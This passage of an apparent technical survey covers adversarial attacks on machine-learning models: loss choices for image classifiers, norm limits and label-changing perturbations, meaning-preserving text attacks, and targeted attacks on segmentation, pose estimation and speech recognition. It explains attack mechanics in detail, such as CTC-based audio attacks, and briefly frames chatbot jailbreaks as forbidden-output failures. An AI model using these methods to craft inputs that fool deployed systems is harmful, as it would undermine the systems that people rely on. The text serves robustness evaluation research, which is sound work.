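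The comparison calls for caution. SDM requires the user to choose the number of cycles, stages and steps, and Liu and colleagues chose these by experiment on some of the same networks and defences that appear in their main results. Their figures also contradict their claim that SDM was strongest at every perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 16/255, for example, Croce and Hein's improved PGD succeeded on 92.9% of images and SDM on 92.6%. The results on ImageNet models, which were not used for tuning, are more reassuring. SDM beat the improved PGD on those models by an average of 1.2 points.

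The probability difference itself was not new. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, had used the same quantity under the name probability margin. They showed how it relates to the older losses. Let $m$ be the wrong label with the highest probability. The logit margin is the sum of two simple terms,

$$z_m - z_y = -\log p_y + \log p_m,$$

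one of which rewards the attacker for lowering the correct label and the other for raising the best wrong one. The gradient of the probability margin combines the gradients of the same two terms, but weights the first by $p_y$ and the second by $p_m$. The weights shift towards the wrong label as it gains probability. In tests on 29 of the most robust published models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they found it stronger than the other individual attacks they tried.

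This seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner, whose two losses based on gaps between probabilities failed more than half the time. Differences in the models and the search probably explain why. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary network that was so confident that small changes barely affected its probabilities, and they had to balance the size of the loss against the distance. Xie and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mostly attacked adversarially trained networks, whose probabilities are often as moderate as the 30% and 20% in the example above. They also took steps based on the sign of the gradient, so its size mattered little. On a network with logits of 400, 300 and 100, the probability margin would fail for the same reason as cross-entropy.

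An evaluator who does not know how a new defence behaves therefore still has reason to run more than one loss. Liu and colleagues' results support this. When they replaced the improved PGD in AutoAttack with SDM and kept the other attacks, the average success rate was 0.41 points higher than the original AutoAttack's. The modified AutoAttack also had a higher success rate than SDM alone on every defence they tested.

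## Limiting the input so that the right answer stays the same

The attacks on image classifiers described so far all keep the altered image close to the original. Without some such limit, an untargeted attack makes no sense. If the attacker may submit any image, the easiest way to change the answer "cat" is to replace the photograph of a cat with one of a dog, which the classifier then correctly labels "dog". *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that this is not an interesting attack.

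Whether an answer is wrong depends on what the altered input really shows. Researchers express this with an oracle $O$, a function that returns the true label of any input. For photographs, the oracle is usually a group of people. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a perturbation $\delta$ adversarial only if $x+\delta$ is a valid input and

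$$O(x+\delta)=O(x), \qquad C(x+\delta)\neq O(x+\delta).$$

The true label has to stay the same, and the classifier $C$ has to get it wrong.

An attack program may try thousands of images, too many for people to label, and labelling them all correctly by computer would require a perfect classifier. Attackers therefore use a constraint set, usually all images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and assume that every image in it has the same true label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes this as label propagation, in which the label of one photograph is applied to every image near it. A computer can then score attacks without further human labelling.

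### What a limit of 8/255 allows

The $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ sizes from the previous section belong to one family. For a perturbation with entries $\delta_i$ and a number $p\geq 1$,

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p=2$ gives $L_2$. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the formula gives $L_\infty$. The $L_0$ count serves the same purpose, although it does not come from this formula.

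On CIFAR-10, the most common limit is an $L_\infty$ norm of 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once. The table compares the largest such change with turning a single black pixel white.

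| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | Colour values changed ($L_0$) | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 8 steps | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

An $L_\infty$ limit caps how much each pixel can change. It allows small changes to many pixels but forbids large changes to a few, although the two can have almost the same Euclidean length and neither is likely to alter what the picture shows.

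People can often see perturbations of this size, although papers often describe them as imperceptible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which people identified most of the altered images once the limit reached 4/255, and over 80% at 8/255. Visible changes do not invalidate the limit, because the definition only requires that a picture of a cat still shows a cat.

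### Why no simple distance matches the oracle

Changes of the same distance can have very different effects on what an image shows. Muthukumar and colleagues give four altered versions of a photograph of a rose hip, all with an $L_\infty$ change of 240/255. It is still a rose hip after random noise, motion blur or stronger colours, but the fourth change turns it into something else. A large distance can also come from a change that barely affects how the image looks. Gilmer and colleagues note that people would hardly notice if a whole image shifted sideways by one pixel, though for most images this is a large change under any of these norms.

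*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that the problem has no easy fix. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true label. If the distance measure does not match the oracle, which assigns the true labels, some changes larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$ keep the true label the same. A model tested with a limit below $\epsilon^*(x)$ can pass and still misclassify images altered by those larger changes. If the limit is above $\epsilon^*(x)$, a model can pass only by giving the wrong answer to some image whose true label has changed.

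A distance that avoided this dilemma would have to place every image with the same label as $x$ closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. Anyone with such a distance could always label a new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and copying the label of the nearest. Building the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

Approximations may still improve on the norms. Some researchers have trained neural networks to measure how similar two images look to people, but attackers can fool those networks too. Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the direction of the change:

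$$d(x,\delta)=\sup_{u}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Here $u$ runs over the directions that lead from $x$ to an image with a different true label. The numerator is how far $\delta$ goes in direction $u$, and $g(x,u)$ is how far one can go in that direction before the true label changes. Every perturbation that changes the true label scores at least 1, so a limit below 1 would exclude them all. Computing $g$ exactly requires the oracle, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the directions from training images of other classes. On ImageNet, their estimate gives low scores to noise, blur and compression even when the norm is large. How well the estimate works elsewhere will depend on how well the training images represent the other classes.

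### Few real attackers need a small change

Many papers on defences cite security as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers have to keep their changes small. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a plausible example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | They found no compelling one |
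| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems genuine to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past both face recognition and guards |
| Any input that carries a required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

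People watching a pirated boxing match will tolerate a cropped picture. A malware author needs a program that runs and does damage, but has no reason to make it resemble an earlier program. Gilmer and colleagues also reject the field's favourite example, a subtly altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. An attacker who wants that result can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

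Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues without a size limit. The network had withstood many attacks within its $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3, but its robust accuracy fell to zero when they changed only the background of each digit, by as much as they liked. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well. This required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to find an error.

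An attacker can even submit unaltered photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended network does, so they are more vulnerable to this attack.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm limits do not match real threats well, and that a model may pass a small-norm test but fail a more realistic one. They argue, however, that a model which fails the small-norm test will almost certainly fail the realistic one too. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make tiny changes, and so can exploit a model's weakness to them. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, likewise calls small-norm robustness "necessary but not sufficient".

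Goodfellow, whose early work helped establish the norm limits, co-wrote the paper with Gilmer and added his own notes to it. He defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may later be useful for security. He also objects to using error on ordinary test images as the main standard, since this amounts to assuming that no attacker is ever present.

The reply is convincing for an attacker who controls the pixels directly. It is weaker for malware, where a small change to a detector's numerical input may not correspond to any working program. It also assumes that the true label never changes within the limit. If the label does change, a model that keeps its answer is wrong, but the test counts it as robust.

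### When the true label changes inside the limit

Tramèr and colleagues tested that assumption on MNIST, the only image task on which researchers had made networks robust at large limits. They looked for altered digits that satisfy

$$\|x'-x\|\leq\epsilon,\qquad O(x')\neq O(x),\qquad C(x')=C(x),$$

where people still see a definite digit in $x'$. They call these invariance adversarial examples, because the model's answer stays the same when it should change. In one of their examples, altering 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and a robust network still answers 3.

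To make such images automatically, without using any classifier, their program took a test digit and searched the training set for the digit of another class that came closest to it after a slight rotation or shift. It then made the test digit as similar to that one as the limit allowed. The program produced 100 images that changed a small number of pixels and 100 at each of two $L_\infty$ limits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

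Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Limit | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed ($L_0$), about 26 on average in successes | 55% | not reported |
| Each pixel by at most 0.3 ($L_\infty$) | 21% | 26% |
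| Each pixel by at most 0.4 ($L_\infty$) | 37% | 88% |

The difference between 37% and 88% suggests that the program missed most of the label-changing images at a limit of 0.4. People agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits, so carelessness does not explain the new labels.

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the limit can change the model's answer. One such model had a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4. On the program's 100 images, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people now gave only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but for many images it guarantees that the model will keep giving an answer that has become wrong.

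Training for robustness appears to make this worse. On images whose label had changed at a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while the network of Mądry and colleagues, trained for that same limit, never did. That test used only about 20 images, but agreement with people also fell in a broader comparison, as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against increasingly large perturbations. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, though the networks trained for large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

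A limit of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255 on photographs, so these results do not show that the usual limit is too large. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network correctly labelled 73.71% of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, which was a record at the time. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altured images that the network got wrong. The researchers classed an image as invalid, meaning that it no longer fitted its label, if fewer than two of the four labelled it correctly and no person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

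If people labelled all the remaining images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%. The network's score is therefore closer to human performance than it looks, and it rises to 79.49% when the invalid images are left out. But the three people all belonged to the research team, and some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack, because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and people mislabelled some of the unaltered ones too. Their accuracy was still about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the attack did change what they saw.

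This probably happened at such a small limit because the network was robust. A robust network responds less to the fragile features that make ordinary networks easy to fool, so the attacker has to change features that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily. If this holds generally, a fixed limit becomes a less reliable guarantee that the true label stays the same as defences improve.

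A model can also keep its answer after an image has stopped showing anything recognisable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual limit by requiring the change to be larger than some minimum while the classifier's answer stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network kept the original label on every image, with nearly full confidence. A separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. The direct test on people had only five participants, who also did much worse than the attacked network. Tests that restrict attackers to small perturbations cannot detect this failure, because the changes are far larger than those tests allow.

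### Keeping the meaning of a text

Text has no equivalent of moving every pixel by a few steps. Readers can see any changed word, and one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attacks on text classifiers therefore usually try to preserve the meaning, and measure this with a similarity score. A sentence encoder, which is a network trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, turns the original and the altered text into vectors $a$ and $b$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

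$$s(x,x')=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, build this score into the attacker's objective. The classifiers they attack read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They train a second network to choose replacement words, using reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. Let $p_y(x)$ be the probability the classifier gives the correct label. The reward is

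$$r=\alpha\,\big(p_y(x)-p_y(x')\big)+(1-\alpha)\,s(x,x').$$

The weight $\alpha$ determines how much meaning the attacker may sacrifice. Suppose an edit lowers the correct label's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 and has a similarity of 0.7 to the original text. With $\alpha=0.5$, the edit gets a reward of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for leaving the text unchanged. With $\alpha=0.3$, the edit gets 0.64 and the unchanged text gets 0.70, so the attacker does better by not making the edit. Unlike a norm limit, the score does not rule out any input, because a large enough drop in probability can outweigh a loss of meaning.

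Chen and colleagues found that adjusting the training settings made little difference and chose a simple setting with $\alpha = 1$, which gives similarity no weight. They instead limit the attack to three replaced words or word fragments and measure similarity afterwards. On three test sets, the attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0%, with average similarities between 0.65 and 0.73. These similarities are higher than those of most of the earlier attacks in their comparison, but they don't measure how often the correct label stayed the same. Three replacements in a short sentence can easily turn an implication into a contradiction. Chen and colleagues report no check by people, so some of the attack's successes may be texts whose correct label changed.

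Earlier work suggests that replacing words with synonyms can change the right answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that makes such replacements. Human judges rated each altered text as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average scores were 0.91 and 0.86 on two datasets. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues argued that this question was too lenient, because two sentences that differ by one word can seem similar but mean different things. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed 4 ("agree") as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and another synonym attack averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", and the classifier changed its answer from positive to negative,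 which seems correct for the altered text.

Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity thresholds until people generally agreed that the altered text kept its meaning, and added a grammar check. With the same search method, TextFooler's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%, so most of its earlier success had depended on the looser limits.

Stricter thresholds do not solve every problem, because the similarity scores can be wrong. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) used human ratings to show that a high sentence-similarity score does not guarantee the same meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that BERT, a language model behind some of these scores, handles negation badly, so a score may hardly change when an attacker inserts "not" and reverses the correct sentiment label. Even a perfect measure of meaning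 would not always keep the right answer the same. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Meaning matters in another way for translation, because a change in the input's meaning should change the output.

Some recent work checks the label or the meaning more directly. *LBA* (2026) reports similarity scores, but also uses the language model GPT-4o to classify each altered text and counts how often the result matches the original label. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering text without changing its meaning, uses a language model to compare the two versions. The model classified every pair that differed only in formatting as having the same meaning, but only 74% of pairs with changed words. Both checks come closer to the oracle than cosine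 similarity does, but they rely on another model, which can also be wrong.

### Failures that do not depend on the input

A wrong label is an input-dependent failure, because "dog" is an error for one picture and correct for another. Some outputs are unacceptable whatever the input was. If a company decides that its chatbot must never give working instructions for a weapon, such instructions are a failure in response to any message. Let $f(x')$ be the model's output and $B$ the set of outputs that should never appear. The two kinds of failure are then

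$$C(x')\neq O(x') \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\in B.$$

In an input-dependent failure, the attacker's change can alter the correct answer $O(x')$ as well as the model's answer, and the limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same. An input-independent failure doesn't require a correct answer to stay the same, so it doesn't need a limit for this reason. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers who attack language models almost always let the attacker submit any text.

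Chen and colleagues still report similarity scores when they apply their method to chatbots, but for a different purpose. A high score there suggests that the altered request still asks for what the attacker originally wanted. A real attacker doesn't need a high score if a completely different request produces the same forbidden output.

Dropping the limit makes attacks harder to compare. Two attacks limited to 8/255 can change an image by the same maximum amount, while two attacks that may use any text can differ in length, number of messages and much else. Dropping the limit also allows more powerful attackers, such as those who can retrain the model. Researchers treat retraining a language model until it provides forbidden information as a real attack because the attacker obtains that information, whereas retraining an image classifier until it makes mistakes shows nothing of interest.

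Attacks that reveal nothing can also satisfy the condition $f(x')\in B$. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output belongs to $B$, so the attack formally succeeds, but the user already had the text. An evaluator worried about dangerous knowledge could require the output to add something harmful that the input did not contain. Success then depends partly on the input again, and someone has to decide how much the model must add. If displaying the text is itself the harm, as when a company's public chatbot posts an insult, repeating the user's words may still be a failure. According to Rando and colleagues, there is no universal standard for which inputs count as valid attacks.

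## Attacks on segmentation, speech recognition and control

An image classifier returns one label, so an attack on it either works or fails. But a segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, a speech recogniser writes a sentence, and a game-playing program makes hundreds of moves. These outputs have many parts, so an attack can partly succeed, and the attacker has to decide how much of the output must be wrong. People also tend to judge these models by a measure that differs from the training loss, and raising one does not always raise the other.

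### Making every region wrong

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) tried to make every part of the output wrong. They attacked segmentation models and also object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object. They treated both tasks as many classifications within one image, one for each pixel or candidate box.

For each image, the attacker picks a random rule that swaps every class for a wrong one, so that all the dog pixels might become "train". Let $l_n$ be the correct label of region $n$, $l'_n$ the wrong label assigned to it, and $z_{n,k}$ the region's logit for class $k$. The attacker minimises

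$$L=\sum_{n\in A}\big(z_{n,l_n}-z_{n,l'_n}\big),$$

where $A$ contains only the regions that the model still labels correctly. After each small step the attacker works out $A$ again, and the search stops when $A$ is empty or the steps run out.

The attack removes a region from $A$ as soon as the region is misclassified, even if the new label is not the assigned one. The assigned labels therefore guide the search, but the attack can succeed without producing them. Among later surveys, *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the attack as untargeted, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as targeted. "Untargeted" fits the stopping rule better.

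Detection is harder because the list of regions is not fixed. An image with $K$ pixels has on the order of $K^2$ possible boxes, but a detector examines only the few hundred it proposes. Once the image changes, the detector may propose different boxes and label those correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore made the detector keep more overlapping proposals during the attack, about 3,000 per image instead of 300. Most boxes the detector might propose later were then close to one the attack had already covered, and the attack got stronger as the proposals became denser.

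Xie and colleagues' attack lowered one segmentation network's score from 65.5% to 4.1% and one detector's from 69.1% to 5.9%. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, the scores stayed close to their original values. The attack targeted only regions that belonged to an object, because they left out background regions to keep the implementation simple.

### How many pixels are enough

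In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a segmentation model mislabel an image's pixels. An attack on a classifier has to meet only one condition, that the image's label is wrong, but an attack on segmentation has a condition for each pixel, which comes to over two million for a 2,048 by 1,024 street photograph from the Cityscapes dataset. The Carlini–Wagner attack cannot handle this many conditions directly, because it searches for a single constant to balance the size of the perturbation against one condition.

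Rony and colleagues gave each pixel its own penalty and counted an attack as successful when 99% of the labelled pixels were misclassified. During the search they gradually dropped the pixels that were hardest to change, up to the permitted 1%, because a few such pixels could otherwise force a much larger perturbation. On every Cityscapes model they tested, the average $L_\infty$ change was below 1/255. This is smaller than the step between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered image would round the change and might weaken the attack.

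The threshold of 99% misclassified pixels is a convention. For a self-driving car, the 1% still classified correctly could include the only pedestrian in the scene, and an attacker who wants to hide that pedestrian needs far fewer pixels to be misclassified.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) fix the size of the perturbation and report the remaining accuracy, so they need no success threshold. They include the background, since a real attacker has no reason to spare it. They also explain that cross-entropy works badly here because pixels that are already wrong largely determine the direction of the attack. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct label's logit is $p_y-1$, so a pixel that is still right, with $p_y=0.9$, contributes a gradient of size 0.1, while a pixel that is already wrong,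 with $p_y=0.01$, contributes 0.99. This difference would hardly matter with a single label, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, but with many pixels the attacker sums their gradients before taking the sign.

One remedy is to drop the misclassified pixels from the sum, as Xie and colleagues did. *SegPGD* (2022) instead splits the loss into one part for correctly classified pixels and one for the rest. The attack first gives more weight to the correctly classified pixels, then shifts weight to the others as they become the majority, according to *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025). Croce and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Its gradient fades as $p_y$ approaches zero, so badly misclassified pixels stop influencing the search.

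Papers disagree about which of these attacks is strongest. *CosPGD* (2023), which introduces another way to weight pixels, reports that ordinary PGD lowered one model's score to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. Croce and colleagues instead found that SegPGD lowered pixel accuracy more than CosPGD in all 18 of their comparisons, which covered both ordinary and robust models.

### A score that no single image determines

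The usual score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class $s$, it compares the pixels the model labels correctly with all the pixels that either belong to the class or receive its label:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s=\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s}$$

$TP_s$ counts the pixels of class $s$ that the model labels correctly, $FN_s$ those it misses, and $FP_s$ the pixels of other classes that it labels as $s$. The mIoU is the average IoU over classes. Suppose an image has 90 background pixels and 10 dog pixels. If an attacker turns the whole dog into background, pixel accuracy is 90%, but the IoU is 0% for the dog and 90% for the background, so the mIoU is 45%. If the attacker instead turns 10 background pixels into dog, the attack is equally successful by the number of wrong pixels, and accuracy is again 90%, but the mIoU is 69%.

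Researchers calculate mIoU over the whole test set, so an attacker working on one image cannot optimise it directly. Croce and colleagues use an upper bound. Removing $FP_s$ from the denominator can only make the fraction larger, and what remains is the share of the class's pixels that the model gets right. Averaged over $K$ classes, this gives

$$\mathrm{mIoU}\le\frac1K\sum_{s}\frac{TP_s}{N_s},$$

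where $N_s$ is the number of pixels in class $s$. The right-hand side is a sum over pixels, each weighted by $1/N_s$, so an attacker can lower it one image at a time. In practice they take $N_s$ from the training images. An attacker who sees only the predicted labels has even less to work with, and *SegPAR* (2026) simply maximises the share of pixels whose label changes.

The table gives results for a robust model on the PASCAL VOC photographs at a limit of 8/255. Without an attack, its accuracy was 92.7% and its mIoU 75.9%.

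| Attack | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 77.8% | 47.3% |
| SegPGD | 74.2% | 41.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 73.9% | 41.3% |
| Cross-entropy on correct pixels only | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| The same, weighted by $1/N_s$ | 77.4% | 38.4% |
| Worst result from the last three combined | 71.7% | 34.6% |

Weighting by class made the attack less effective at lowering accuracy and more effective at lowering mIoU, as expected. The differences grew with the perturbation limit. At a limit of 12/255, SegPGD reduced this model's mIoU to 15.8%, and the combined attack reduced it to 5.5%.

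### Houdini and the task loss

Segmentation is one of several tasks in which developers train a model on one measure and judge it by another. They train pose estimators, which locate a person's joints, to reduce the error in a map of probable joint positions, but judge them by the share of joints placed close enough to the correct position. They train speech recognisers with a loss based on the probability of the correct transcript, but judge them by word error rate, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A measure used to judge a model is called a task loss when a higher value means a worse output. Like a classifier's label, the task loss has no useful gradient.

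Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, built a surrogate that includes the task loss. Let $y$ be the correct output, $\hat y$ the output the model returns, $g(x,\cdot)$ the score it gives to a complete output, and $\ell(\hat y,y)$ the task loss. Houdini is

$$\ell_H=\Pr_{\gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\big]\cdot\ell(\hat y,y).$$

The first factor is the probability that random noise $\gamma$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, exceeds the correct output's margin over the predicted one. This probability changes smoothly with the scores, which gives the attacker a gradient. A probability is never more than 1, so Houdini is never more than the task loss. And because the model returns its highest-scoring output, the margin is zero or negative, which makes the probability at least one half. Therefore

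$$\tfrac12\,\ell(\hat y,y)\le \ell_H\le \ell(\hat y,y).$$

Suppose a recogniser gets four words out of ten wrong, a task loss of 0.4, and its output scores 1 higher than the correct sentence. The probability is then 0.84, and multiplying it by the task loss gives a Houdini value of about 0.34. If the lead grows to 3, Houdini rises to almost 0.4. Houdini is a lower bound on the task loss, which is useful to an attacker because a value of 0.34 guarantees a word error rate of at least 34%.

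At the start of an attack, when the model is still right, $\hat y$ equals $y$, so the task loss and Houdini's gradient are both zero. Cisse and colleagues therefore replace $\hat y$ with another output, such as the one with the second-highest score. Houdini can then be positive while the model's real output is still correct, so the guarantee that it is a lower bound on the real task loss no longer holds.

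The gradient reveals something else. Write $\Delta$ for the margin $g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)$. The derivative of Houdini with respect to the score of $\hat y$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\Delta^2/2}\,\ell(\hat y,y),$$

and with respect to the score of $y$ it is the same with a minus sign. For a single pair of outputs, the task loss therefore changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. An attacker who uses only the sign of the gradient takes the same step as with a plain margin loss. The exponential can also vanish, as the cross-entropy gradient does when logits are far apart. If the scores differ by 20, it is about $10^{-87}$. Cisse and colleagues expect the difference to be small for a well-trained network. When an output has many parts with separate scores, the factor can at least give some parts more weight than others.

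They compared Houdini with each model's training loss. The table shows the root-mean-square size of the perturbation when the model's score had dropped to 50% for pose or to half its original value for segmentation, and again when the search ended.

| Attack | Training loss, halfway | Houdini, halfway | Training loss, end | Houdini, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
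| Pose, targeted | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Segmentation, targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini needed clearly smaller changes in the untargeted attacks. Its advantage was smaller in the targeted attacks and disappeared in one case, although the paper claims that Houdini did better every time. On pose estimation, attacks using Houdini left no joint in the right place after about 100 steps, while attacks using the training loss had not done so after 300. Many of the resulting poses still looked like ordinary mistakes, with left and right limbs confused or joints taken from a neighbour, even though the official measure counted them as total failures.

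Cisse and colleagues attacked 2,620 speech recordings. At the smallest distortion, Houdini produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high as the training loss did. For every recording, $\hat y$ was the phrase "forty two", so each recording's task loss was constant, and the improvement probably came from using a margin. They did not test a plain margin loss, so their results cannot separate the effect of the margin from that of the task loss.

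About 100 listeners tried to tell altered recordings from the originals and were right 53.73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Cisse and colleagues describe this difference as not significant. But with at least nine listeners for each of 100 recordings, 53.73% is slightly higher than guessing would usually produce.

### Reaching an exact sentence

Cisse and colleagues tried targeted attacks on speech recognition, but the transcription came close to the target sentence only when that sentence sounded much like the original. Otherwise, the transcription was wrong but did not resemble the target. They concluded that speech was much harder to attack in this way than images.

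A year later, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made a speech recogniser output any sentence they chose. They had little interest in untargeted attacks, because an error such as "sentense" for "sentence" raises the word error rate but hardly helps an attacker. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly.

Their main loss was the ordinary training loss for speech, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The recogniser they attacked, DeepSpeech, cuts a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. Merging repeats and then removing blanks turns a row of symbols, one per frame, into text. Many rows, called alignments, give the same text. With three frames and "_" for the blank, five alignments give "ab": aab, abb, ab_, a_b and _ab.

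CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them. If $\Pi(t)$ is the set of alignments that give the text $t$, and $f_{i,k}$ is the probability of symbol $k$ in frame $i$, then

$$\Pr(t)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(t)}\ \prod_i f_{i,\pi_i},\qquad \mathrm{CTC}(t)=-\log\Pr(t).$$

The table gives made-up probabilities for the three frames.

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
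| b | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| blank | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The alignment aab has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.256. The other four have probabilities of 0.256, 0.032, 0.128 and 0.032, so "ab" has a total probability of 0.704 and a CTC loss of 0.35. A real recording has too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently by reusing partial results. Because the sum includes every alignment of the target text, the attacker does not have to decide when each letter should occur in the recording.

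Carlini and Wagner minimised the squared size of the perturbation plus a constant times the CTC loss of the chosen phrase, under a cap on loudness. Each time they found a solution, they lowered the cap, and they stopped when they could find no more. They tried ten wrong phrases on each of 100 recordings, and every attempt succeeded. The perturbation's average loudness was −31 decibels relative to the recording, so its peak was about 1/35 as high. They compared this to the background noise of a quiet room while someone is talking. Loudness ranged from −45 to −15 decibels, and at −15 the perturbation's peak is more than a sixth as high as the recording's.

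CTC loss, the training loss that did worse than Houdini in the untargeted tests, was enough for the targeted goal, even though that goal looks harder. The difference between the goals partly explains this, for the same reason as with cross-entropy on labels. A low enough CTC loss for a chosen phrase means that no other phrase is likelier, while a high CTC loss for the correct transcript may only make the recogniser switch to a transcript that differs by a letter. The two papers also attacked different systems and used different searches, which may also have contributed to the success.

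CTC has the same weakness as cross-entropy on pixels. If the recogniser already writes "ABCX" and the attacker wants "ABCD", lowering the CTC loss also makes the A more like an A. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the alignment $\pi$ that their first attack had produced, held it fixed, and minimised a margin for each frame:

$$\sum_i c_i\,\max\Big(\max_{k\neq\pi_i} f_{i,k}-f_{i,\pi_i},\ 0\Big)$$

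The printed formula has its two terms swapped. A frame adds nothing to the loss once the desired symbol scores highest, and each frame has its own constant $c_i$, so one difficult letter does not increase the weight on all the others. The average perturbation fell to −38 decibels, with a peak amplitude about 1/80 of the recording's.

The refined attack, however, is guaranteed to work only if the recogniser uses greedy decoding, because its loss is designed for that rule. Greedy decoding picks the most likely symbol in each frame. A recogniser that compares several alignments often produced a transcription that was closer to the target than to the original but did not match the target exactly.

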